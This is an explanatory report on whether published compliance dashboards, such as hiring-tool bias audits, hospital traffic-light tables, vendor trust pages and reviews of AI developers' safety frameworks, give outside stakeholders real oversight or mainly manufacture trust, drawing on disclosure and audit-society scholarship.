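# Compliance Dashboards: Real Oversight or Audit Theatre for Non-Expert Stakeholders?

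## What compliance dashboards show and to whom

A compliance dashboard summarises whether an organisation's conduct meets a rule or standard, and the organisation either builds the display or supplies the data for it. It may be a page of coloured boxes for a board of directors, a web page of security certificates, a searchable public database or the published summary of an audit. The monitored organisation holds the full records, and readers see only a summary. Many readers are overseers, meaning people outside the organisation who try to judge its conduct, such as regulators, customers, trade unions, journalists or rejected job applicants.

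Organisations that use AI systems now publish compliance dashboards, in formats that hospitals and computer-security departments used earlier. Some people think published monitoring gives outsiders real oversight, while others think dashboards mainly produce trust. A third view is that the dashboard itself settles little either way, because its worth depends on who controls the evidence behind it.

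### Three kinds of display

Hospital boards in England commonly review performance in tables coloured red, amber and green. Each row is a measure, each column is a month, and each cell's colour shows whether the figure met its target. In *National Health Service (NHS) trust boards adopt statistical process control reporting*, Riley, Burhouse and Nicholas (2021) wrote that the boards of NHS trusts, the public bodies that run England's hospitals, still used these reports more than any other tool to understand performance and gain assurance. Trusts publish their board papers, so people outside the organisation, such as patients and local reporters, can read the same tables. Jacolow (2026), in *Don't Let a Green Cyber Dashboard Give Your Board a False Sense of Security*, describes corporate dashboards that turn complex evidence about computer security into percentages, trends and traffic-light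 colours.

A vendor's trust page serves buyers. Software companies, Anthropic and OpenAI among them, keep a public page that lists the security standards they meet, often with a tick beside each control, such as the encryption of stored data. The document behind the ticks is usually a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on whether a service company's security controls meet a professional standard. Vendors tend to release the full report only under a confidentiality agreement, so a casual visitor sees the badge and a serious customer may see the report. (Some trust pages have turned out to be false.)

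The third kind is the searchable library. Meta's Ad Library lets anyone look up adverts running on Facebook and Instagram by advertiser or keyword, and European Union law requires the largest platforms to keep such a repository. A library holds individual records, while the other displays hold summaries, so it is much more useful to someone with a particular suspicion. The platform still decides, within legal requirements, which records to include and what a search can find.

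### From an event to a colour

When a tool that screens job applications rejects a woman, her rejection appears on a dashboard only if software logs it. The tool's vendor and the employer decide what the log includes, and they might record the date, site and score but not her sex. A dashboard can also miss whole systems. Advai, a company that sells an AI-risk dashboard for "non-technical stakeholders", conceded in a 2023 case study on the British government's website that the product's insights are only as good as its connection to the customer's models. Staff have to connect each new model and disconnect each old one, and a model that nobody connects does not appear on the dashboard.

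Then somebody defines the metric. For hiring tools this is usually the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men go forward, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. In New York City, where a 2021 law requires employers to publish bias audits of such tools, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set the formula in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. An employer who interviews only the top tenth could therefore turn away nearly every woman even though the published rates are equal. For most rows on most dashboards, no regulator defines the metric, so the organisation writes its own definition.

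The results also depend on whose applications are counted. Under the New York rule, a vendor may pool data from several employers, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The auditor may also leave any category that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the impact-ratio calculations. DCWP's worked example covers 2,571 applicants, and the only impact ratio below 0.8 in its tables is 0.789, for the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. An auditor could lawfully drop that ratio, leaving none below 0.8. The summary would still have to give the number of applicants in that group, their selection rate and the auditor's reason for the exclusion, so a patient reader could recalculate the ratio. A further 250 people in the example are left out of every ratio because their sex or race is unknown.

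Aggregation determines how much of that population each number covers. One display may give a ratio per site per month and another a single ratio for the year, and the analyst who builds the display chooses unless a rule settles the matter. *Making data count The Essentials*, a guide from a training programme that teaches NHS staff to plot their figures over time, gives an example from staff sickness. On a rolling twelve-month average, sickness looked low from May to September 2021, but the monthly figures for the same staff showed it running high. Regulators also aggregate. Under the hiring guidelines in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's regulations (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies look first at the "bottom line" of the whole selection process. If that shows no adverse impact, they will not usually expect an employer to examine the separate steps.

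The New York rule has no pass mark, so whoever colours the result has to choose the threshold between pass and fail, customarily 0.8. That figure comes from the "four-fifths rule" in the same federal guidelines, which date from 1978. Agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. Under the EEOC text, a smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant. A coloured cell usually leaves out both exceptions.

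The legal basis for the 0.8 line is now weak. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact (liability for unequal outcomes, whatever the employer's intent) are unconstitutional. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to the 1978 guidelines from its hiring regulations. National Law Review reported that the EEOC's published agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027. People who build dashboards may well keep using 0.8 out of habit after the text it came from is gone.

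The last step is choosing the colour and what to print beside it. *Making data count The Essentials* includes a table for a talking-therapy service whose target was to treat at least 75% of patients within six weeks of referral. The figure fell from 87.8% in April 2022 to 75.0% by November, but every cell was green. Adam Sewell-Jones, an executive at NHS Improvement, which then oversaw NHS trusts, wrote in the foreword to its *Making data count* (2022) that green "can provide false assurance and mask deteriorating performance", and that red can mislead in the opposite direction. A chart of the same figures over a longer period makes the decline obvious, and charts in NHS England's *Integrated Performance Report* (2026) cover at least two years as standard.

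### One green light over two sites

The numbers below are an illustration and describe no real employer. A company uses one hiring tool at two sites.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 90 of 180 (50%) | 90 of 180 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Site 2 | 6 of 60 (10%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 0.33 |
| Both sites | 96 of 240 (40%) | 108 of 240 (45%) | 0.89 |

The display is green because the combined ratio of 0.89 is above the 0.8 line. But at site 2, women are only a third as likely as men to advance. The gap there is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is hard to attribute to small numbers.

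Nobody has lied, the log is complete, the formula is standard, and the arithmetic is right. But the colour depends on how many people happened to apply at site 1. If 60 women and 60 men had applied there and half of each had been selected, the combined rates would have been 30% and 40%, the ratio 0.75, and the display red, even with the same results at site 2.

Pooling data is still defensible, because small groups can show large gaps by chance. If a company tests 20 fair sites separately, with a 5% false-alarm rate at each, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Someone has to decide how many missed problems to accept in order to avoid false alarms. On a compliance dashboard, that person usually works for the monitored organisation, and a reader looking at a green cell cannot tell what they decided.

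### Detection, deterrence and trust

People who say that a dashboard "works" can mean that it leads to detection, deterrence or trust. Detection means that an overseer learns of a specific problem it did not know about, as when a union finds out that site 2 rejects nine women in ten. Deterrence means that the monitored organisation behaves better because it expects detection, as when the manager of site 2 reviews the tool's settings because somebody might ask about them. Trust means that the reader becomes more willing to apply for a job there, buy the product or leave the company alone.

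Evidence that a dashboard improves detection, deterrence or trust is weak evidence that it improves the other two. A survey in which customers say a trust page reassures them measures only trust. Several years without findings could mean that deterrence is perfect or that detection is failing, and an outsider can't tell which. A display that raises trust benefits everyone when the organisation deserves that trust, but it is a problem when it raises trust regardless. In this report, audit theatre means oversight activity that raises trust about as much when there is a problem as when there is none.

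### What a green light is worth

That definition suggests testing any display by asking how much more likely it is to show a green light when all is well than when something is wrong.

Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 organisations have a certain problem, and that a display is green for 95% of the 900 without it, which is 855 organisations. If the display is also green for 90% of those with the problem, the chance that a green organisation has the problem is 90 in 945, or 9.5%, compared with 10% for all organisations. If the display is green for only 20% of those with the problem, the chance falls to 20 in 875, or 2.3%.

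A green light multiplies the odds that all is well by the rate of green lights among sound organisations divided by the rate among organisations with the problem. The odds start at 9 to 1. In the first case, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so the odds rise only to 9.5 to 1. In the second, it is 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, so they rise to about 43 to 1. The other colours are also more informative in the second case. An organisation that is not green has a 64% chance of the problem under the second display, compared with 18% under the first. Both displays are green for nearly every sound organisation, and a visitor looking at one screen could not tell which display it was.

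The colour fails this test for the two sites. If site 2had selected women and men equally, 18 of each, the combined ratio would have been 1.00 and the display green. The display is also green at the actual ratio of 0.89, so the colour doesn't reveal the problem at site 2. The number underneath did change a little, and a separate row for each site would have made the problem clear.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats monitoring AI systems as signal detection, in which the overseer succeeds only by having the relevant cue, noticing it, and interpreting it correctly. The combined ratio fails the first condition because site 2's figure is not on the screen. The talking-therapy table showed all its figures, but it fails the second condition because the colour gave people a reason not to read them.

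The hard part of the test is finding the second rate, which is how often a display is green when there is a real problem. No display can supply this. Somebody has to find the unsound cases another way, for instance through a back-check (a repeat measurement by an independent party), and then look up what colour the display was at the time.

### Who is looking, and what they can do

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate work by people whom an organisation designates and trains for it. Most readers of a compliance dashboard, by contrast, are non-expert stakeholders, who are affected by the system or responsible for judging it but lack the training to examine it directly. They differ greatly in what they can do with a finding.

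A company director who learned of the 0.33 at site 2 could order managers to suspend the tool that afternoon. A customer can refuse to sign or require a repair in the contract, though the purchasing officer who reads the trust page often wants the deal to go through and has little reason to investigate. A regulator with statutory authority can demand the log and impose a penalty. Unions can bargain over the tool or bring a grievance. Journalists can publish, which sometimes prompts all the others to act, but they can rarely compel anyone to hand over a record. Some of these people are opposed overseers, who gain when a problem comes to light while the monitored organisation loses. Examples include a union in a dispute and a rejected applicant with a lawyer.

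The applicant has the most at stake but the least information to act on. In New York, the employer's notice must tell her how to request an alternative selection process, if there is one, but DCWP does not require the employer to offer one. She can still sue, because the Justice Department's opinion does not eliminate private or state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). On the Justice Department's reading of the law, she would have to show that a specific hiring practice caused the unequal outcome, then name an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with a smaller gap. A public page showing 0.89 in a green box gives her no reason to think she has a case.

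## The case that published monitoring gives outsiders real oversight

The argument for published monitoring is more than a century old. Its supporters expect an employer that must publish its figures to behave better. They also expect someone with more time and training than the rejected applicant to read the figures for her, so she doesn't have to find the problem at site 2 alone.

### Brandeis and the bankers' fees

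In *What Publicity Can Do* (1913), Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later joined the US Supreme Court, wrote that "sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants". He was writing about the fees that investment banks took for selling shares and bonds to the public, though people now quote the line about openness in general. The syndicate that promoted the Steel Trust had received securities that yielded $62.5 million in cash for a few weeks' work. Small investors ultimately bore such costs, and although they were free to refuse, they didn't know the figures. Brandeis argued that if every offer had to state the bank's commission, investors would turn down the overpriced ones and fees would fall without any official setting them. He pointed to London, where the public had recently taken only about 10% of nine new issues, apparently because buyers thought the middlemen were keeping too much.

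He also wanted the commission stated "in good, large type" in every notice, letter and advertisement. He thought that only filing a statement with an official would be almost as useless as a food manufacturer sending its ingredient list to a government department and leaving it off the label. He believed an earlier British law had largely failed partly for this reason and partly because investors could waive their right to the information. He would probably not have been satisfied with a vendor that shows everyone a badge but shows the SOC 2 report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

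### The conditions in *Full Disclosure*

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) give the fullest modern version of the argument in *Full Disclosure*, which examines eighteen policies that make organisations publish specific facts for a specific purpose. They began as sceptics but came to think that some policies worked well and others were costly failures. They wrote that the successful ones supplied "facts that people wanted in times, places, and ways that enabled them to act".

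Advocates of published monitoring favour the example of Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to display a hygiene grade from A to C since 1998. Diners see the grade at the door as they decide where to eat, and they know the scale from school. Some avoid restaurants with a C, and the lost trade prompts managers to clean their kitchens. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Daniel Ho and colleagues disputed the hospital result in a 2019 reanalysis. This is also an easier case than a compliance dashboard because county inspectors, not the restaurants, assign the grades.

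Fung and colleagues concluded that information has to fit into decisions that both the organisation and its readers already make.

| | For the reader | For the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The facts help her reach a goal, and she has a real choice | Her response affects profit, reputation or another goal |
| Compatibility | The facts reach her when and where she decides, in a usable form | Her response reaches managers through channels they already watch |
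| Comprehensibility | She can relate the facts to her decision | Managers can tell what she is reacting to |

A disclosure policy can fail because readers can't act on the information, or because their actions give the organization no reason to change. Workers who read that their factory uses a dangerous chemical may have no other job to go to. Residents who move away from a polluting plant cost its owner nothing. Fung and colleagues rated only three of the eight policies with the most research behind them highly effective: company accounts, the restaurant grades and mortgage-lending data. They rated three others moderately effective and two ineffective, including the published death rates for heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania.

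Some problems don't suit disclosure. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the book's closing chapter, lists three conditions for using it: people must agree on how to measure improvement, the organisation must be able to improve, and the public must be willing to accept different results in different places. The US Congress could have put labels on leaded petrol and let drivers choose, but it banned the fuel because it would not accept that some children would breathe more lead than others. The last condition is hard to meet for hiring tools, since few people would accept discrimination at site 2 just because the employer had published it.

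### Why a few readers may be enough

The most common objection is that hardly anyone reads disclosures. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have pressed it hardest, arguing roughly that mandated disclosure almost never works. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agreed with much of what they wrote but called that claim "far too broad". What he calls static disclosures are meant to help buyers choose among the products already on sale, and buyers do need to read these. Dynamic disclosures are meant to give sellers a stronger incentive to improve quality.

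Deterrence might need only a few careful readers. Suppose, for illustration, that an employer would save $200,000 by leaving a faulty hiring tool alone but lose $1 million if somebody exposed it. On average, leaving it alone loses money once the chance of exposure passes 20%. If each careful reader of the employer's page independently has a 10% chance of spotting the fault, two readers bring the chance of exposure to 19% and three bring it to 27%. Three careful readers are therefore enough, even if ten thousand other visitors only glance at the green box.

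But that calculation depends on each reader having a 10% chance of spotting the fault. If the display leaves the fault out, that chance is zero, and a million readers would do no better than three. The single combined ratio for the two sites comes close to leaving it out. The calculation also works only if the employer treats everyone alike. If a vendor can repair the tool only for the customer who complains, a careful reader's complaint doesn't protect anyone else.

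Deterrence might work for a while even if nobody reads the published results. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) reviewed the psychological research in *Disclosure* and found that disclosure often changes the people who provide information much more than the people who receive it, though "sometimes for the worse". One explanation they discuss is the "telltale heart effect", in which people who must disclose something overestimate how closely others are looking. A company that made this mistake would fix its tool even without readers, but it might stop once its web statistics showed that it had none.

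*Disclosure as Distribution* argues, in a softer reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, that "the absence of total success is not the same thing as failure". That is fair, but it is a low standard for a policy that also costs money and may mislead people.

### Reading on other people's behalf

Mortgage lending is the closest precedent for the hiring tool. Under a 1975 law that Congress strengthened in 1989, US lenders disclose their loans by race, sex, income and census tract (a small neighbourhood unit). Few borrowers consult the figures before choosing a lender, but community groups, economists and bank regulators have used them. According to Fung and colleagues, the figures left little doubt that racial discrimination in lending was prevalent. Advocacy groups then built public cases against particular banks and negotiated with them. Banks were most responsive when they wanted to merge, because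 they then had to show that they met their legal duties to lend in local communities.

The campaigners had a statistic they could break down by neighbourhood, and they had it at a time when the bank needed something. A single published approval ratio for the whole city would have been much less useful to them.

Intermediaries make mistakes, and some have interests of their own. American factories report their toxic releases in pounds, and journalists widely treated the totals as a ranking of danger to health. They labelled factories the "worst" polluters even though a smaller release of a more toxic chemical could do more harm. Brandeis came across a banker's account of how his firm had given $10,000 of stock to the president of a leading local bank, who might some day have to give an opinion of the shares, "to teach him not to shrug his shoulders". Brandeis therefore wanted every offer to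 name everyone who was getting a cut, so that investors could tell whether their adviser was disinterested.

### Comparison between firms

An impact ratio of 0.85 means little to a job-seeker on its own, and it passes the customary threshold of 0.8. But if twenty employers in the same industry calculate the ratio in the same way for the same year, and nineteen of them are above 0.95, the managers at the twentieth need to explain why theirs is lower. They can't blame the labour market, because the other nineteen recruit from it too. Brandeis remarked that a banker with reasonable fees could have no objection to making them known. Similarly, once most firms publish their ratios, readers may suspect the ones that refuse.

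Voluntary dashboards rarely let outsiders compare organisations, because each organisation picks its own measures. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, argued that journalists, consumer groups and competitors often want the missing facts but cannot compel anyone to release them, and that only government can require the same measures in the same format at the same time. New York's hiring rule sets the formula, but two employers that rely on the same pooled audit will publish identical ratios even if their own results differ.

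Companies often object that people will game a published measure or that publication will reveal trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that these concerns can also mask self-serving behaviour by the decision-maker. They would make the duty to disclose depend on how an algorithm's errors are distributed and how accurate its proxies are (the measurable things it uses in place of what the decision-maker wants to know). Such a duty could apply to site 2.

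### The legal risk of a false statement

An employer that publishes nothing about its hiring tool has made no statement for anyone to prove false. Anyone suing over that silence usually has to show that the law required the employer to speak. Legal scholars treat liability for nondisclosure separately from liability for deception, as *Taking Information Seriously* (Craswell, 2006) does. In American securities law, the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that shareholders cannot sue over pure silence under the main rule against misleading statements, although they can sue over a half-truth.

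Suppose the employer states on its page that no site had an impact ratio below 0.8 last year. Anyone with the log could check that. If the true figure at site 2 was 0.33, a customer who relied on the page may have a legal claim, a regulator may treat the statement as deceptive, and a court can order the employer to hand over the log. A prudent company lawyer will ask for the site figures before the page is published, so somebody checks them even if nobody sues. Requiring executives to sign personally may strengthen this effect. When the law made chief executives sign their companies' toxic-pollution reports, some said they were focusing on the total for the first time.

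The same threat gives lawyers a reason to publish less. A green box commits the employer to very little, and the combined ratio of 0.89 was accurate. When a committee of the US Institute of Medicine called for hospitals to disclose serious errors publicly, doctors argued that fear of liability would drive physicians to hide their mistakes. A coalition of medical and hospital associations helped to defeat the proposal. Legal risk therefore helps outsiders most when a rule dictates exactly what the organisation must state.

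### Testing everything, all year

Auditors have traditionally tested a sample of a company's transactions once a year. Since around 1990, the accounting scholar Miklos Vasarhelyi and colleagues have argued for wider coverage through continuous auditing, in which software tests transactions as they happen and passes the exceptions to a person.

Checking every decision can catch far more than sampling when faults are rare. Suppose a hiring tool makes 100,000 decisions a year and breaks one of the employer's rules in 100 of them, perhaps by rejecting people for a career break that it should ignore. An auditor who draws 60 decisions at random has about a 6% chance of picking any of those 100. Software that tests every decision will catch, on the same day, all the faults that its test can recognise. With only a yearly audit, a fault that begins just after one audit could run for twelve months.

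Software runs only the tests somebody has written, and only on the data in the log, so it would not flag the gap at site 2 unless somebody had told it to compare sites. Internal audit departments have promoted the method more than outside auditors have, so the results usually go to managers. People who hold this view see a compliance dashboard as a way to share those results with people outside the organization.

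### Reviews of AI developers' safety frameworks

By May 2025, twelve companies that build the most advanced AI systems had published safety frameworks. These set out how the companies will keep catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a system, to an acceptable level. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) observed in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that outsiders, and many of a company's own directors and staff, often cannot tell whether the company follows its framework. They proposed having an independent reviewer check. Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

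Proponents argue that outside review deters lapses, since employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. A reviewer may also detect breaches that the company has overlooked, and staff sometimes tell an outsider things they have not told senior managers. The most distinctive argument is that good evidence that a competitor is keeping its promises could reduce the pressure to release untested models, because some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released.

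How much outsiders would learn from a compliance review depends on which version the company chooses. In the minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm looks at documents such as organisation charts and public statements, and the company then announces that a review took place. In the comprehensive version, accountants and technical experts also interview staff and examine code and monitoring systems, checking each year against a detailed list of controls. The company publishes a summary, gives key stakeholders the detailed results in private, and delays some work until it complies in the key areas. The announcement from a minimal review would be almost no evidence of compliance, because a company that broke its framework could make it too. Even the comprehensive review doesn't establish whether the framework is adequate, which Homewood and colleagues treat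 as a separate question. They also concede that an inaccurate review could create "a false sense of security".

### What would count against this view

Low traffic to a dashboard would be only weak evidence against this argument, because a few good readers are enough. Independent measurements that showed no change in conduct after publication began would be stronger evidence, especially if the published figures improved over the same period. Researchers can check for this in places such as China, which publishes factories' emissions data, and in the reports that European law requires from large online platforms.

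If journalists, unions and analysts nearly always learned of problems from leaks, whistleblowers or court orders rather than from displays, then displays would not be giving them the information they need. If firms with good published figures did no better than others in unannounced inspections, then comparing firms by their published figures would not be working. And if companies could leave false displays up for years without being sued or fined, the legal risk would be mostly theoretical.

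Like a green light on a dashboard, continuous tests and third-party reviews would be weak evidence that an organisation is sound if organisations with a problem passed nearly as often as sound ones.

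## The case that dashboards mainly produce trust

Sceptics suspect that organisations with a problem pass compliance checks nearly as often as sound ones. The best-known version of their argument is in *The Audit Society* by Michael Power (1997), an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. Since the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, the environment and much else. Power asked why a society would spend so much on checking. Part of his answer was that audits comfort people, and can keep doing so without finding much.

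### Power's argument

An auditor can't watch every operation in a hospital or every payment in a bank, so auditors came to examine the organisation's own controls. They check, for example, whether the hospital has a procedure for reviewing operations and whether staff signed the forms. This is much cheaper, and an outsider can learn a good deal from it if the procedure works. But an organisation can follow good procedures and still do bad work. An old criticism of ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management, is that a company could be certified for making useless products, such as concrete life jackets, provided it made every one the same way.

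Organisations then change so that auditors have something to examine. The ten minutes a nurse spends calming a frightened patient would otherwise go unrecorded, so the ward introduces a form for it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". The European Union's AI Act follows the same pattern. It requires a risk-management system, technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. In certain cases an outside body examines the documents and the procedures for building and deploying the system. It may also test the system, but excellent paperwork still gives the vendor of a poor tool an early advantage.

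People expect an audit to catch fraud or warn of a collapse, but auditors promise much less. Accountants usually treat this "expectations gap" as an embarrassment. In a 1994 essay, also called "The Audit Society", Power described it as a "political resource" that lets auditors earn the fees that go with high expectations and lets regulators appear to be in control. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an audit worked. If the company survives, the audit may have helped, or there may have been nothing to find. If the company fails, people tend to blame that particular auditor and call for more auditing.

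An employer that faces complaints about its hiring tool could adopt a policy on fair AI, appoint a committee to oversee it, and pay an auditor to confirm that the committee meets every quarter. Its public page would gain three accurate ticks, even if Site 2 still rejected nine in ten women.

### How the work goes on unchanged

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained why a gap can last between an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies and procedures) and what its staff do all day. They argued that organisations adopt much of this structure because governments, professions and the public consider it proper. Conforming brings money and acceptance, whether or not it improves the work.

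But general rules often fit particular cases badly. If managers enforced every rule closely, they would only make public "a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". They therefore keep the structure but loosen its connection to the work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals and don't check their work closely. They set goals that nobody can fail, such as a hospital's goal of treating patients rather than curing them. Figures on results are no longer visible, and inspection becomes ceremonial.

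None of this requires anyone to lie, unlike the conduct alleged against Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain security certifications. Staff assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith, and outsiders cooperate by overlooking oddities. Meyer and Rowan also thought that committed staff often work hard informally to get good results. It is therefore hard to tell from a decoupled organisation's formal structure whether its work is good or bad.

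They expected more ceremony where results are hard to judge. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has taught a graduate badly. A hiring tool is more like the school, because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done the job.

Decoupling does not fit easily with the second step of Power's argument, that organisations remake themselves for auditors, because decoupling leaves the work unchanged. Power's book allows for both outcomes and calls the remaking colonisation. An investigator would suspect decoupling if the recruiters at site 2 had never opened the fair-AI policy, and colonisation if they spent their Fridays filling in forms about it and perhaps favoured candidates whose files are easy to defend. The public page could show the same three ticks in both cases.

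### Why openness need not earn trust

An audit that exposes waste and corruption may well reduce people's trust in government, as Heald (2018) points out in *Transparency-generated trust*, which concerns the auditing of public money. Yet governments often assume that openness increases trust. Heald compared a 2015 survey of trust in institutions with a 2015 index of how open governments are about their budgets. Five of the countries he lists have scores out of 100 on both.

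| | Trust in institutions | Budget openness |
|---|---|---|
| India | 79 | 46 |
| Indonesia | 78 | 59 |
| China | 75 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 46 | 75 |
| Sweden | 45 | 87 |

Five countries from the top and bottom of a trust survey can't establish a general pattern, and Heald doubts that respondents all mean the same thing by trust. The figures still give some reason to doubt that openness reliably produces trust.

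Heald says trust is worth valuing when it is justified. On that view, a good dashboard should sometimes make its readers trust the organisation less. He also distinguishes nominal transparency, which does well only against a checklist, from effective transparency, which gives clear and unbiased information to people who can use it. He differs from Power in expecting nominal transparency to damage trust eventually, when people discover that it misled them. That may be too hopeful for compliance dashboards, because the better a dashboard hides a problem, the longer people take to discover it.

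He also suggests a motive for managers. A clean audit from a prestigious firm gives them legal and reputational cover if something later goes wrong, because they can say they hired the best advisers available. They could therefore want the audit even if no customer ever read it.

Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue in *Seeing without knowing* that publishing everything about an algorithm would not be enough to govern it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access to the system could not say precisely where the fault lay. A company can also release so many trivial records that nobody finds the important one. A system that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did when somebody inspected it. Exposure also achieves little against a company that doesn't mind the shame. Data brokers, who trade in personal information, have so far stayed in business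 despite calls for openness.

Ananny and Crawford would have overseers look across the whole arrangement of people, rules, data and code. If the manager of site 2 had set a higher cut-off score than the manager of site 1, someone who read every line of the tool's code could miss that. Power's auditors examine the wrong thing, but outsiders could examine the right thing and still not understand it. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) adds that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience.

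These objections apply much less to simple figures on outcomes. A union official who sees the selection rates at site 2 can tell that they need explaining without understanding the tool.

### Security theatre and audit-washing

The security technologist Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security theatre" in the early 2000s for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. One of his examples was the office lobby guard who asks every visitor for photo identification, although nobody has explained how having it makes a visitor harmless. Schneier adds to the sceptics' case by separating the feeling of safety from actual safety, since people can feel safer or less safe than they are. Power wrote mostly about the feeling, but showing that a display is theatre requires measuring both.

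Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu applied a similar idea to algorithms in a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute. They warned of "audit-washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to claim that its system is fair or lawful. They wanted any audit regime to specify who does the audit, what the auditor examines and which standard applies. Their complaint is more practical than Power's because lawmakers could act on it.

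In 2021 HireVue, which sells hiring assessments, announced that an outside audit had found its assessments to work as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and wrote in Fast Company that it covered one narrow use. It did not examine the facial analysis that people had criticised the company for using. Readers of the announcement could therefore have trusted the assessments too much even if the auditor made no mistakes.

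### What Power's critics say

Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, accuses Power of an "aversion to empirics". Power had written that how people use the idea of an audit matters more than what audits "really" are, which let him treat a financial audit and a medical audit as one phenomenon. Maltby thinks the differences matter. She notes that some British standards help to distinguish safe electrical goods from those that electrocute people.

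She also cites a 2004 study of public-sector management in eight countries by Christopher Hood and colleagues, who found that the role of audit had, if anything, declined. They called the thesis of an audit explosion "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", meaning that its supporters had looked for cases where what they wanted to explain had happened. Power had invited this criticism by urging researchers to focus on evidence of negative consequences.

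The same mistake is easy to make with dashboards. Suppose 100 organisations each have a problem. The dashboard turns red at 80 of them, and they fix the problem before outsiders notice. At the other 20 it stays green, and the problem becomes a scandal. A researcher who studies only scandals will find a green dashboard in every case and may conclude that dashboards are worthless, although they caught 80 of the 100 problems.

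In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) addressed this criticism and two others, that he had concentrated on Britain and that he hadn't explained what makes the effects persist. He answered with a model of how audit trails form inside organisations, which he had set out in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021). The model may explain why auditing keeps growing despite the complaints, but it doesn't supply the missing count of problems that audits caught.

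An audit can also be both a ritual and a way of detecting problems. Maltby gives the example of a 1997 Ernst & Young report that described lethal dangers to workers at a factory in Vietnam. Nike had commissioned and paid for the report, so on Power's account it should have been a source of comfort. Nike learned of the dangers from the audit, but the report was for internal use and no display showed its findings to outsiders. The public read about them only because somebody leaked the report.

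Maltby ends by suggesting that complaints about audit come from professionals who resent being held accountable. That may be true of some, but it is irrelevant to whether audits work, and it is a little unfair to Power. He wrote in The Independent in 1994 that audits, often very demanding ones, were necessary because business and the public sector tended towards fraud and waste without strict oversight. He objected to letting one narrow kind of audit displace local and face-to-face accountability.

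Comfort may also be justified. Schneier himself later defended some security theatre, after seeing the electronic bracelets that hospitals put on newborn babies to prevent abduction. He put the risk at about 1 in 375,000 births. The bracelets probably did little to reduce it, but parents were much more afraid than the risk warranted, and a cheap bracelet made their fear more proportionate. This defence works because somebody had counted abductions independently of the bracelets. An employer that wants to reassure applicants in the same way needs independent evidence that its tool is fair, and it could publish that evidence instead.

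### Which green lights look alike

The sceptics' argument holds only if displays look much the same whether compliance is good or bad, which is the green-light test. Neither Power nor Meyer and Rowan measured how often that happens. They gave reasons to expect it, but those reasons apply to some parts of a dashboard far more than to others.

A tick beside "fair-AI policy adopted" is weak evidence that an employer's tool is fair, because any employer can write a policy. If 95% of employers with a fair tool have one, and so do 93% of employers with an unfair tool, a reader who sees the tick should be almost as worried as before. An impact ratio for each site is more informative, because an employer with a problem at one site can't show a good figure there without changing its conduct, the definition or the data.

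Continuous auditing also weakens the first step of Power's argument, since auditors turned to systems of control partly because they couldn't check everything. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) asked whether digitisation means his thesis needs adjusting. Some of the old difficulty remains, because the monitored organisation still keeps the log.

Maltby's history includes a case in which readers had more say. In the mid-nineteenth century, the cotton-spinning companies of Oldham, in the north of England, had many small shareholders, each with one vote regardless of holding. According to the accounting historian Steven Toms, the companies used amateur auditors from among the shareholders and published the audited accounts in local newspapers, and shareholders relied heavily on these accounts. By the end of the century, large investors had bought out most of the small ones and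 changed the rules to one vote per share. The new owners preferred their inside knowledge of the mills to the audit.

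## The case that control of the evidence decides the matter

The amateur auditors of Oldham were shareholders in the companies whose books they checked. If the managers had picked the auditors and decided which ledgers they could open, the newspapers could have printed the same figures, but a small shareholder would have had much less reason to believe them. People who hold the third view likewise expect a compliance dashboard's worth to depend mostly on who chose the figures, who supplied the data and who could check it.

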